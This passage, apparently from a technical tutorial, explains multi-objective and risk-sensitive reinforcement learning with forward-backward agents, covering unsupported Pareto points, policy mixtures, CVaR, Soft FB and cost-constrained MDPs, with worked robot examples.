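Comparing two routes at a time, the user prefers B to A and C to B because the preferred route is faster, but prefers A to C because A is safer. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking can represent them. The filter avoids the cycle by measuring the tolerance from the safest candidate, but its choice then depends on which candidates the search finds. Given only B and C, the filter selects C. If a longer search also finds A, the filter rules out C and selects B.

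## Compromises that no set of weights selects

Some reasonable compromises never come out on top of a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a robot gathers supplies each evening and has three policies. One brings back 10 loads of wood and no fish, another brings back 10 fish and no wood, and the third brings back 4 of each. A user who wants to cook supper needs both, so only the third policy is any use. (Farama Foundation's *Grid-World*, a list of simple test environments, includes a similar task in which an agent must collect fish and wood to light a fire.)

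Let w be the weight on wood and 1 − w the weight on fish.

| Wood, fish | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The balanced policy scores 4 at every weight, while the better of the other two never scores less than 5.

### Supported and unsupported points

One result Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the achievable results that no other dominates. If the robot has to pick one of the three policies, all three results are on the front. A point on the front is supported if some set of non-negative weights gives it the highest weighted sum, and unsupported if none does. Here (4, 4) is unsupported because it lies below the straight line between the other two points. Route 4 in the lamp example is unsupported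 for the same reason, which is why a convex coverage set can leave it out.

A coin toss between the two extreme policies averages 5 loads of wood and 5 fish, which is more of both than (4, 4). Someone who stores supplies for the winter and cares only about the total should therefore prefer the coin toss. In the lamp example, taking route 3 on 80% of runs and route 2 on the rest averages 12.4 steps with a 0.8% risk, while route 4 takes 13 steps with the same risk.

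Tossing a coin never produces supper, though, because the robot returns each evening with only wood or only fish. Similarly, a user who needs the robot to arrive within 13 steps on every run should choose route 4, since route 2 is too slow and routes 1 and 3 are riskier.

### Averages have no gaps, but single runs do

When the user cares about expected returns and accepts random policies, mixing policies fills every gap in the front. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) describes the set of expected returns of all policies as a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides, and proves that the front lies on its boundary. The set has this shape because returns are linear in the occupancy measure and the achievable occupancy measures also form a convex polytope.

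Every point on the front of a convex shape is optimal for some weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states this for stochastic policies and shows that it can fail for deterministic ones. But those weights may not select the point, because other points can be equally good. At w = 0.5 the coin toss scores 5, the same as both extremes, and at any other weight it scores lower than one of them. An agent with equal weights therefore has no reason to toss a coin, and an FB agent will usually settle on one extreme.

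The user can ask for the mixture separately. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers any rule for combining objectives, linear or not, that always favours improving one objective when the others stay the same. The best policy under such a rule is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies from the Pareto front, where K is the number of objectives. The proof depends on the shape of the achievable set, so the result should carry over to discounted returns.

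With two objectives, a pretrained agent therefore needs to randomize between at most two policies. It can collect and score candidates as it would for a strict priority, then calculate the best mixture and draw one embedding from it at the start of each run. None of this requires further training, and the same method can keep the average of an unwanted quantity within a limit.

The gaps return if the policy must be deterministic or if the user judges each run separately. In the second case, mixing policies at random doesn't help, because the user judges each run before the results are averaged. For example, the user might value each supper by the scarcer of its two supplies.

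| Policy | Scarcer supply, after averaging over runs | Scarcer supply in each run, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Always wood | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 0 |
| 4 of each | 4 | 4 |

### Maximising the worst objective

A common way to balance objectives is to maximise the lowest expected return, min(J₁, …, J_k). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that this worst-case rule also describes robust decision problems, where the returns come from several possible models of the environment and the agent has to do well under the least favourable one.

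Skalse and Abate's result that no Markov reward can rank policies by their worst objective has one exception. If the same objective has the lowest return under every policy, that objective's reward alone gives the correct ranking. The coin toss shows why other cases fail. The worst-objective rule ranks the toss above both extreme policies, because it scores the toss at 5 and each extreme at 0. A Markov reward can't produce that ranking, because it always gives the toss the average of the two extremes' scores.

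The rule also depends on the units. If the user records fish in grams, and each fish weighs 500 grams, wood has the lower score under almost any mixture. The robot then maximises the minimum by collecting wood on 99.8% of runs. The user therefore has to put the objectives on comparable scales, which takes as much judgement as choosing weights.

To explain their result, Skalse and Abate describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between a unit of one reward and a unit of another. Its best choice may depend on how much of each it already has. This matters more for single runs than for averages. With γ = 0.9, tossing a coin at every step gives expected returns of 5 and 5, while alternating gives 5.26 and 4.74. The lower of the two expected returns is therefore higher with the coin toss, but alternating guarantees at least 4.74 of each reward on every run, whereas an unlucky series of tosses can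 produce almost none of one. Alternating depends on the previous choice, so a policy based only on the current state can't do it unless the state records that choice.

### Searching a frozen agent for a Pareto front

Users often want to see the possible compromises before choosing one. Azmani, Nowé and Rădulescu (2026), in *From Reward-Free Pretraining to Pareto Fronts*, a workshop paper from May, extract a set of compromises from an FB agent without changing its pretraining. MORL-FB, by contrast, uses the objectives during training. Their procedure has four steps:

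1. Collect states from practice runs and compute B(s) for each, which gives a pool of candidate embeddings. The pool can also include random vectors.
2. For each set of weights, estimate the candidates' returns on every objective by running their policies, and select the candidate with the highest weighted sum.
3. Run the selected policy again and record its returns.
4. After trying all the weights, keep the results that no other result dominates.

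They tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine loses a point at every step until it reaches a treasure. Deeper treasures tend to be worth more but take longer to reach. The reference front has ten points, and in the concave version the treasure values make it bend inwards, so points in the middle can be unsupported, like (4, 4). The convex version has the same layout with different values, and the mirrored version flips the layout.

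Azmani and colleagues trained an agent for a million steps on the default layout and used it for all three versions. For each version, the table gives the share of the front they recovered, averaged over five seeds, using the better of two ways to build the candidate pool.

| Version | Recovered with 41 weights | Recovered with 121 weights | Complete fronts with 121 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 0.84 ± 0.12 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 2 of 5 |
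| Convex | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 5 of 5 |
| Mirrored | 0.82 ± 0.10 | 0.98 ± 0.04 | 4 of 5 |

Step 2 selects by a weighted sum, so if the pool stays the same and the estimates are exact, it can't select an unsupported point for any weights. On a front that bends inwards along its whole length, only the two ends are supported, so exact selection would recover 2 of the 10 points. Azmani and colleagues nonetheless take the concave result as evidence that their procedure isn't limited to the points that weighted sums can find. The mirrored result raises the same question, because the Farama Foundation's list describes that map as a harder version of the concave one.

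One possible explanation is that the pool changes from one set of weights to the next. In the supper example at w = 0.7, the all-wood policy scores 7, the balanced one 4 and the third 3, so the balanced policy wins if the pool for that weight lacks the all-wood one. Each extra weight would then add another chance of this, which fits the rise in recovery from 41 to 121 weights. In a separate test on the concave version, recovery rose from 0.80 with 41 weights to 0.92 with 121, and stayed there with 161. With a fixed pool and exact estimates, extra weights couldn't add unsupported points.

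However, Azmani and colleagues don't say whether they drew a new pool for each weight. They also mention an optional short trial to screen candidates, which could discard policies that need many steps to reach a valuable treasure. Noise in the estimated returns could have a similar effect, but there should be little noise because the submarine always starts in the same place and the FB policies are greedy. The high recovery on the concave version remains unexplained.

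The results do show that the agent had policies for most of the unsupported points. Each outcome in the game corresponds to reaching a particular treasure. If a practice run reached that treasure, the pool contains B(s) for its location, which is the embedding for the target "go there". A user can therefore get an unsupported compromise by naming a single target, even though no weighting of treasure and time selects it. This wouldn't work for a compromise such as walking at a moderate speed with moderate energy use, which doesn't correspond to arriving at any one place.

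A simpler procedure would omit the weights. The agent could try every candidate once and keep all the results that no other result dominates. This would find (4, 4) whenever the pool contained a policy that achieves it.

In the second test, Fruit Tree Navigation, an agent turns left or right at each branch until it reaches a fruit with six nutrient values. With 61 sets of weights, the procedure recovered all 7 points of the front for one pair of nutrients, all 5 for another, and 8 of 10 for a third. These results come from a single seed. By design, every fruit is the best choice for some set of weights on all six nutrients, but this needn't be true when only two nutrients count.

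Both environments are small and discrete. Azmani and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on pretraining that covers the behaviours users will later want, and that they have not yet shown it works for continuous robot control. The method also requires running many candidate policies, which would be slow and perhaps dangerous on real hardware.

### Building a repertoire of behaviours

Quality-diversity search looks for many different solutions without using weights. The designer chooses a behavioural descriptor, which summarises what a policy does, and a fitness function, which measures how well it does it. The search divides the possible descriptors into cells and keeps the fittest policy in each one. In the supper example, if the descriptor is the amount of wood and the fitness is the number of fish, the three policies fall into different cells and the search keeps all of them,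 including (4, 4). It also keeps dominated policies that are the fittest in their cells, so the user has to remove these afterwards.

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, September 2026) runs this search over the embeddings of a frozen agent. Each round takes embeddings from the cells, alters them, runs the resulting policies and keeps any that improve on the policy already in their cell. An embedding has 50 numbers, while the policy networks that standard methods search have about 20,000 weights. For example, the descriptor can be an ant robot's position in a maze and the fitness its energy efficiency.

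On two simpler walking robots, searching over embeddings did somewhat better than searching over network weights and improved faster. In the ant maze and in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the methods that search over network weights found almost nothing useful, while searching over embeddings filled many cells with good policies. A complete search used 200,000 runs, so the method is better suited to preparing a range of behaviours in simulation than to answering a single request quickly.

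The search worked even when pretraining was only partly complete. Search performance rose sharply in the first 40,000 training steps and soon levelled off, while the agent's ability to convert a reward directly into a good policy kept improving. Bendib and colleagues suggest that an agent acquires varied behaviours early in training and learns to select the right one later. If so, a user who can try out policies may find a compromise in an agent that would respond badly to a reward prompt.

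They also found that averaging two stored embeddings helped the search, whereas averaging two policy networks gave no consistent benefit. The averages tended to produce intermediate behaviours. Averages need not do so in an exact FB agent, as the abrupt switch between routes 1 and 2 at k = 80 shows. A trained network only approximates that agent, and the approximation may smooth some of the jumps.

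The search can't go beyond what the agent learned in pretraining. Bendib and colleagues call this "a hard ceiling on behavioral expressivity" and suggest fine-tuning the agent during the search as a possible remedy.

### Soft FB and general utilities

An FB agent may have no policy that chooses between actions by coin toss at every step, in which case no search over its embeddings will find one. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions, which we can call "wood" and "fish". The embedding is the list of the two rewards, and each policy always takes the action with the higher reward. This satisfies both FB conditions exactly, so the agent is optimal for every reward function.

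Suppose the user wants the agent's choices to be as varied as possible, as measured by entropy. Each policy in the family always takes a single action, so its entropy is 0. The best policy chooses each action half the time and has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. When the two rewards are equal, the FB conditions would allow this policy, but they don't require it.

Entropy is a general utility, because it is a differentiable but nonlinear function of the occupancy measure. To cover such objectives, Bagatella and colleagues developed Soft FB, which learns random policies as well as deterministic ones. During training, the agent receives a bonus for the entropy of its action choices in each state it visits. Its score for an action is

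F(s, a, z)ᵀz + the expected discounted sum of future entropy,

and it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of this score. In the one-state example, if the reward for wood is higher by 1, the agent chooses wood 73% of the time. If the difference is 5, it chooses wood 99.3% of the time.

The length of z therefore matters in Soft FB in a way it doesn't in ordinary FB. A longer z makes the reward count for more relative to the entropy bonus, so the policy becomes less random. A fully deterministic policy would need an infinitely long z. To bound the search, Bagatella and colleagues replace z with z/(‖z‖ + 1), which always has a length below 1. The zero vector then gives uniformly random actions, and policies approach those of ordinary FB as the length approaches 1.

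They prove that for any general utility, if training is exact, some embedding gives a policy as close to optimal as the user likes. The proof, for finite environments, has three steps:

1. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. With the reward log π(a|s), the total of reward and entropy bonus is a sum of negative KL divergences from π. Its maximum is 0, which the agent reaches by following π. Soft FB therefore includes every such policy.
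2. Take the best policy for the user's utility and replace it with uniformly random actions a small fraction α of the time. Every action now has a positive probability, so Soft FB includes this policy too.
3. This changes the normalised occupancy measure by at most 2α/(1 − γ) in total. Since the utility is a continuous function of the occupancy measure, the loss can be made as small as desired by reducing α.

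The minimum of two expected returns isn't differentiable where they are equal, which is often where the best compromise lies. But the proof uses only continuity, so it also covers the worst-objective rule.

The theorem doesn't specify which embedding to use. Bagatella and colleagues sample 1,024 embeddings, estimate the occupancy measure of each one's policy, calculate its utility and select the embedding with the highest. This search needs no new experience in the environment. They estimate occupancy either from the product FᵀB (the "implicit" model) or with a separate generative model (the "explicit" model), which adds computation to pretraining.

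They first tested the method in a simple world where the agent picks a point in the plane and stays there. One objective was the smaller of the time spent near a target and the time spent away from it, so the best policy lands near the target half the time. The scores below are averages over three seeds, scaled so that 1 is roughly the best possible.

| Objective | FB, implicit | FB, explicit | Soft FB, implicit | Soft FB, explicit |
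|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explore as widely as possible | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Maximise the worse of two objectives | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

Soft FB did better on the two objectives that call for random choices, but it needed an accurate estimate of occupancy. On the worst-objective task, the rank correlation between estimated and actual performance was 0.47 with the implicit model and 1.00 with the explicit one. FB's surprisingly good score of 0.79 may come from the slight noise left in its policies, since a policy aimed at the edge of the target region can land on either side.

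Soft FB's advantage on the worst-objective task didn't carry over clearly to more complex simulated robots, where the objective was the smaller of a robot's average speeds along two directions or joints. With explicit models, Soft FB scored 0.44 on a walker, where FB scored 0.51, and 0.52 in a maze, where FB scored 0.34, though the maze scores had large uncertainty. On a four-legged robot it scored 0.08, barely above the 0.07 of an FB policy picked at random. Bagatella and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy may be enough for some of these objectives. For example, a robot can balance its two speeds by moving first in one direction and then in the other. When they asked for varied states and actions together, which requires randomness, Soft FB was far ahead on all four robots.

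Learning random policies didn't seem to harm performance on ordinary rewards. With z at full length, Soft FB matched FB's returns and exceeded them on the four-legged robot.

Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires embeddings of unlimited size and very flexible policy networks, so a real agent will learn a narrower set of policies. They used embeddings of 50 numbers and suggest that larger ones may need a better search method than random sampling.

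Even an exact Soft FB agent can't express every preference for balance, because a general utility depends only on the occupancy measure, which averages over runs. In the one-state example, an agent can toss a coin once and follow the result for the whole run, or toss a new coin at every step. Over a long run, an agent that tosses at every step usually collects a fair amount of both supplies, while an agent that tosses once always ends up with none of one supply. Every general utility scores the two policies equally, because they have the same occupancy measure.

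## Risk preferences

Some users would accept a lower average return for a more reliable result. Skalse and Abate describe a choice between a certain return of 5 and a gamble that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it, but a cautious user might prefer the certain 5.

Economists often model such caution with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the return grows. If utility is the square root of the return, the certain option scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble scores ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66. To give this preference to an agent that accepts only reward functions, the user needs a reward whose total over a run puts runs, and gambles between them, in the same order as the utility function does.

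### Why a new reward can't bend the total

Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, no Markov reward can reproduce the square root, logarithm, exponential or quadratic utility of another reward's return. If two reward functions rank all possible runs in the same order by return, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This affine transformation can't make an agent more cautious because it leaves the ranking of policies by expected return unchanged.

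A simplified version of the proof relies on runs with equal returns. Suppose the agent can earn 0, 5 or 11 at every step, and γ = 0.5. The steps have weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2, so earning 5 at every step gives a return of 10. The agent can also earn 11 at some steps and 0 at the others. Depending on which steps it chooses, the total weight of the 11s can be any number from 0 to 2, just as binary digits can express any number in that range. If the total weight is 10/11, the return is again 10.

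The two runs have the same return, so they must have the same utility. But if the user replaces each reward with its square root, the steady run scores 4.47 and the mixed run 3.02. The runs stay tied only if the middle reward stays 5/11 of the way from the lowest to the highest. The same argument applies to the reward for every other state and action, so the user can change only the scale and zero point of the rewards.

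With γ below 0.5, some of these ties are impossible. If γ = 0.4, the first step counts 1 and all later steps together count 0.67, so the 11s can't count for 0.9. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs its condition on γ, but the theorem fails when γ is very small. With γ = 0.1, the first difference between two runs can outweigh everything after it. Step rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 then rank all runs in the same order as rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1, although the returns aren't affine transformations of each other. These exceptions hardly matter in practice, because γ is usually at least 0.9.

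### Final outcomes and running totals

The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, so a reward can reproduce any transformation of the return. They consider this exception less relevant because the user would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write the reward, and the reward wouldn't have the same effect in a different environment.

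Their objection is weaker when everything that matters is in the final state. Suppose a robot makes one trip to fetch firewood, and its state on return includes the number of loads it brought back. The user can set the final reward to the square root of that number without knowing the odds on any route. If all trips take equally long, an exact FB agent scores the certain 5 loads at 2.24 and the other option at 1.66, so it brings back the 5 loads. The user can change the reward function for the next trip without retraining the agent.

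But the agent's features must be able to represent the curve. If the only feature describing the wood is the number of loads, least squares fits a straight line to the square roots, so the agent takes the gamble.

When value accumulates, the agent also needs the running total. Suppose the robot has already collected some loads when it faces the same choice, and the user's utility is the square root of the day's total.

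| Loads so far | Expected utility of the certain 5 | Expected utility of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 | Certain 5 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 3.12 | Certain 5 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 5.02 | Gamble |

The better choice changes at just over 10 loads, so a policy given only the robot's position can't always choose correctly. If the designers include the total in the state before pretraining, the user can again put a concave reward on the final state. The user can't add the total later, because F, B and the policy network will all have been trained on states without it.

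A program outside the agent could count the loads and switch to a different embedding after the tenth. But the agent can't determine when to switch, because F(s, a, z) assumes the agent will follow the same z for the rest of the run.

### Conditional value at risk and exponential utility

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR at level 0.5 is 0. At level 0.95 it is 5.21, and at level 1 it equals the mean, 5.5. A user who compares options by CVaR therefore prefers the certain 5 for any α below about 0.92. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) studies a broader family called spectral risk measures, which average CVaR over several levels.

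For a return G, an equivalent formula is

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of ( b − E[max(b − G, 0)] / α ).

For a fixed threshold b, this penalises each unit by which the return falls short of b. Whether another loss matters depends on how close the running total is to b, so the agent again needs that total.

Ordinary training can fail to produce a risk preference. *Value Flows* (2025) includes a test in which a chain of states ends in a highly variable reward. The policy with the highest average reward always accepts that risk. Q-learning immediately converged to that policy and didn't learn a risk-sensitive one.

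Exponential utility avoids the need for a running total in some problems. It gives a return G the value

U_β(G) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)],

where a negative β makes the user cautious. With β = −0.1, the gamble is worth 4.06, so the user prefers the certain 5. Adding c to every outcome adds exactly c to the utility, which means that the loads already collected don't affect the choice. As Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, explain, the best policy for a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting needs only the current state and the time step. Even so, Skalse and Abate's theorem still rules out a reward whose total equals this utility on every run.

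### What the occupancy measure reveals about spread

A stationary policy chooses its actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone. For such a policy, the occupancy measures from all starting states determine how much returns vary. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, prove this by recovering the policy's transition probabilities. In a finite environment, let M be the matrix with one row of occupancies for each starting state. The matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy is then

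P = (I − M⁻¹) / γ,

where I is the identity matrix. Given P and a reward for each state, we can work out the probability of every return. If M counts state-action pairs instead, it also gives the policy itself, because dividing the time spent on an action in a state by the total time in that state gives the action's probability.

In the three-state world, the policy that goes left a third of the time has the row (1, 3, 6) for the start state. With rewards of 2 on the left and 1 on the right, its mean return is 12. If we didn't know the dynamics, we couldn't tell from that row alone whether the agent visits both sides on every run or only one. The rows for the left and right states, (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), show that it stays on whichever side it enters, so its return is 18 a third of the time and 9 otherwise.

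An FB agent uses F(s, a, z)ᵀz to estimate a policy's expected return, which is linear in the successor measure M. It can't compute the variance or CVaR of the return this way, because neither is linear in M. It also can't recover the transition matrix P from its estimate of M if the representation dimension d is smaller than the number of states, because the matrix formed from FᵀB is then not invertible.

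If a policy uses memory, even an exact occupancy measure may not reveal the spread. Suppose an agent stays in one state and earns 1 for choosing wood and 0 for choosing fish, with γ = 0.9. These policies have the same occupancy measure and a mean return of 5:

| Policy | Lowest possible return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and repeat the chosen action | 0 | 5.00 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0 | 1.15 |
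| Toss a coin for the first action, then alternate | 4.74 | 0.26 |

The first and last policies both use memory, and one is far riskier than the other, but no general utility can tell them apart.

### Distributional successor measures

Wiltzer and colleagues keep the information that averaging removes by using a distributional successor measure, which gives the probability of each run's occupancy measure. For the mixed policy in the three-state world, it assigns probability 1/3 to (1, 9, 0) and 2/3 to (1, 0, 9). Multiplying each occupancy measure by the rewards gives returns of 18 and 9 with the correct probabilities. This works for any reward function chosen after training, as long as the reward in each state isn't random.

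Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the distribution with a set of generative models, each producing the states of one possible future. The models learn together from a consistency rule much like FB's. They predicted returns substantially more accurately than simulated runs from a learned one-step model, whose errors built up over time.

They also tested whether the method could rank policies by risk. They trained models for two policies in a windy grid world and then introduced new rewards. Under one reward function, the first policy had the higher mean and the second had the higher CVaR at level 0.4. The models ranked the policies correctly on both measures. An ordinary occupancy model that ranks policies only by their mean must get one of these comparisons wrong.

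This method evaluates a policy but doesn't find the best one. A user with a small library of policies could train a model for each and pick the policy with the highest CVaR on a new reward. An FB agent has a different policy for every z, so the model would need z as an input. Without such a model, the user could run each candidate policy in a simulator and average its worst returns, but 1,000 runs provide only 100 returns for estimating CVaR at level 0.1.

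### Risk-aware successor features

Gimelfarb and colleagues go further and build a new policy from a library. For each stored policy, the agent keeps the usual successor features ψ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features' sums vary together. It approximates exponential utility for a new task w by

ψᵀw + (β/2) wᵀΣw,

which is the mean return plus β/2 times its variance. This score is quadratic in w, but the agent can still compute it for new weights without further training. It then combines the stored policies in the same way as ordinary successor features. Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that if the utilities are exact, the combined policy still does at least as well as every policy in the library.

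The guarantee depends on including risk in the scores. In one example, an agent crosses a grid with two types of trap. It has stored the best cautious policies for two tasks, one where both types carry a penalty of 20 and one where neither carries a penalty. In the new task, only one type carries the penalty of 20. The agent finds the best cautious route, which combines parts of both policies, when it scores them by exponential utility but not when it scores them by mean return, even though each policy was optimal for its own task.

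The approximation can fail when the stakes are large. With β = −0.1, it gives a utility of 3.99 for the gamble between 11 and 0, close to the exact 4.06. If the prize is 110, the exact utility is 6.9 but the approximation gives −96, so an agent using it would choose a guaranteed 0 over a gamble whose worst outcome is 0.

In experiments with 128 navigation tasks, the risk-aware agent earned less reward than an agent using ordinary successor features, but its failures became less frequent over time while the other agent's became slightly more frequent. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four targets and was then tested on eight new ones. The regions around some targets, mostly new ones, gave random penalties. The risk-aware arm usually hovered near a dangerous target without entering its region, and it had far fewer failures.

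For the arm, Gimelfarb and colleagues ignored correlations between features to make learning practical. This can understate risk, since the total of two penalties that always rise together varies more than it would if they were independent. They also say that conditional value at risk (CVaR) would be hard to include because it depends on percentiles, which the mean and variance don't determine.

### Uncertainty about the dynamics

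In the original gamble, the user knows that the chance of winning 11 is one half. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, and the user doesn't know which. The mean is still 5.5 overall, but it is only 3.3 if the chance is 30%. Someone who is happy to gamble at known odds might still choose the certain 5 here. More data can show whether the chance is 30% or 70%, but the gamble is still risky once the user knows the odds.

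*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to uncertainty about transition probabilities, so the agent is cautious about what it hasn't learned. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "robust" in a different sense, as it addresses errors that FB agents make about actions missing from their training data.

In September 2026, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extended successor features to environments whose dynamics change. They assume that transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, with weights p. If the stored policy comes from an environment with the same dynamics, its value is

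Q(s, a) = pᵀτw,

where w describes the reward and τ is a learned matrix that depends on the state, action and policy. If the dynamics differ, the formula applies the new dynamics only to the first step. Their bound on the loss therefore grows with the difference between the old and new dynamics. Part of it depends on the least similar dynamics in the library, because any stored task can determine the agent's action.

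The experiment used a small grid with a reward of +1 in one corner and −1 in the square below it. The agent trained on four combinations of step cost and probability of moving as intended, and was then tested on 620 combinations with the true w and p supplied. It chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features, which trained in the same environments but had no input for the dynamics. The test doesn't show how well the method would work in a large environment or with learned features.

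When the agent often moves in an unintended direction, the best policy takes a longer route that avoids the −1 square. Nikulski and colleagues call this risk-averse, but the agent is still maximising expected return, and the longer route has a higher expected return because accidents are more likely. If the same agent had the correct odds for the original gamble, it would choose the gamble, which averages 5.5, over a certain 5.

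## Things to avoid and budgets to keep

Some users care about an unwanted behavior only when it passes a limit. A warehouse manager might let a delivery robot spend a few minutes in the loading bay, where forklifts drive, but no longer, even if staying would allow more deliveries. A weighted sum can't represent such a limit directly, because it applies the same penalty to every minute in the bay.

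Researchers usually define such problems as constrained Markov decision processes. These add a cost function c and a limit b to the usual states, actions, dynamics and rewards. If J_r(π) is a policy's expected discounted reward and J_c(π) is its expected discounted cost, the agent has to

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ b.

This limit applies to an average over runs, which may not be the limit the user has in mind.

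### Four kinds of limit

Suppose the manager can choose between two policies. With the detour policy, the robot stays out of the bay on 99% of runs, but on the other 1% it takes a wrong turn and gets stuck in the bay for 100 minutes. With the crossing policy, it spends 2 minutes in the bay on every run.

| Limit | Detour policy | Crossing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the bay | Breaks it | Breaks it |
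| Enter on at most 5% of runs | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Average at most 1.5 minutes in the bay | Keeps it (1 minute) | Breaks it (2 minutes) |
| Spend at most 10 minutes there on any run | Breaks it | Keeps it |

Researchers use the word "safety" for several of these limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) limits the probability of a violation, while *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) limits the average cost and also sets a safety condition on individual states. The limits are sometimes equivalent. If the budget is zero and costs can't be negative, keeping the average at zero means never incurring any cost, which is how *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) defines a hard constraint. If a run can have at most one accident, the average number of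 accidents per run equals the probability of an accident.

A linear reward representation directly estimates only the average. Estimating the probability of entering the bay requires a state that records past visits, and applying a budget to each run requires one that records the minutes used so far, just as the firewood robot needed its running total.

Discounting also weakens the limit. With γ = 0.99, a minute in the bay at step 200 counts for 13% of a minute at the start, so a policy can stay within a discounted budget by entering the bay later. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that costs may have a different discount and time horizon from rewards. An ordinary FB agent learns its occupancy measures for one γ, so it has to use the same discount for costs and rewards.

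### Why a budget is not one reward

Skalse and Abate's theorem on weighted sums also rules out budgets. Skalse and Abate consider a user who ranks every policy that keeps the budget above every policy that breaks it. Among policies that keep it, the user prefers more reward, and among those that break it, less cost. As a corollary, no Markov reward gives this ranking, with three exceptions:

- Every policy keeps the budget, so only the reward matters.
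- No policy gets below the limit, so only the cost matters.
- Ranking policies by reward gives the same order as ranking them by how little they cost, so either is enough.

We can see why with a robot that chooses at random, before each run, whether to use the bay. If it uses the bay, it makes 10 deliveries and spends 6 minutes there. Otherwise it makes 4 deliveries and spends no time there. Using the bay with probability p gives an average of 4 + 6p deliveries and 6p minutes. If the budget is an average of 3 minutes, the manager prefers higher values of p up to 0.5, but prefers p = 0 to p = 0.6. Under any Markov reward, the score is linear in p, so it can't increase up to 0.5 and then drop.

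A strict priority has the same ranking problem, but in a finite environment a large enough weight still makes the right policy optimal. Here even that can fail, because the best choice is p = 0.5 and a straight line is highest in the middle only if it is flat, which makes every p optimal.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for ranking policies by how many of several thresholds they meet. No Markov reward gives that ranking if some policies meet one of the thresholds and others miss it.

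They also discuss limits on what an agent could do, such as a requirement that it always be able to return to its starting point. Markov rewards typically can't express these either. A building manager could list the states from which the robot can't get back and penalise them, but the list would be wrong in another building. A learned quasimetric might help to compile such a list, because the distance from each of these states to the starting point is infinite.

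### Putting a price on cost in a frozen agent

An agent that accepts only rewards can still look for a price that keeps its average cost within the budget. This is Lagrangian relaxation, and the price k is the Lagrange multiplier. With a frozen FB agent, the procedure would be:

1. Compute separate embeddings for reward and cost, z_r and z_c.
2. Choose a price k ≥ 0, form z = z_r − k·z_c, and take the policy π_z.
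3. Estimate the policy's cost as F(s, a, z)ᵀz_c, where s is the start state and a is the action that π_z takes there.
4. If the estimate is above b, raise k. If it is below b and k is above 0, lower k.
5. Repeat until the cost is as close to the budget as it can get without exceeding it.

With an exact agent, raising k never raises the cost. To see this, let π₁ be optimal at price k₁ and π₂ at a higher price k₂. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own price:

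J_r(π₁) − k₁J_c(π₁) ≥ J_r(π₂) − k₁J_c(π₂),
J_r(π₂) − k₂J_c(π₂) ≥ J_r(π₁) − k₂J_c(π₁).

Adding the two lines gives (k₂ − k₁)(J_c(π₁) − J_c(π₂)) ≥ 0, so J_c(π₂) is no higher than J_c(π₁). The user can therefore find the right k by repeatedly halving an interval, without running the robot or retraining the network.

Whether this still counts as zero-shot depends on the definition. Di Ventura and colleagues propose a strict standard, "instant extraction", under which the work of finding a policy doesn't grow with the number of policies the agent has stored. They place methods that search among stored policies in a grey area outside this standard. Halving an interval 20 times is a very small search, but each step depends on the agent's estimate of its own cost.

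### Where no price works

Suppose the robot now has a third policy, which uses the bay sparingly. Each policy gives the same result on every run, and the budget is 3 minutes.

| Policy | Deliveries | Minutes in the bay | Score at k = 0.5 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the bay freely | 10 | 6 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| Use it sparingly | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Stay out | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

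When k is below 1, the agent uses the bay freely and exceeds the budget, and when k is above 1, it stays out of the bay and uses none of the budget. At k = 1 these two policies tie, and both score higher than the sparing policy. No k selects the sparing policy because it is an unsupported point, like the balanced supper.

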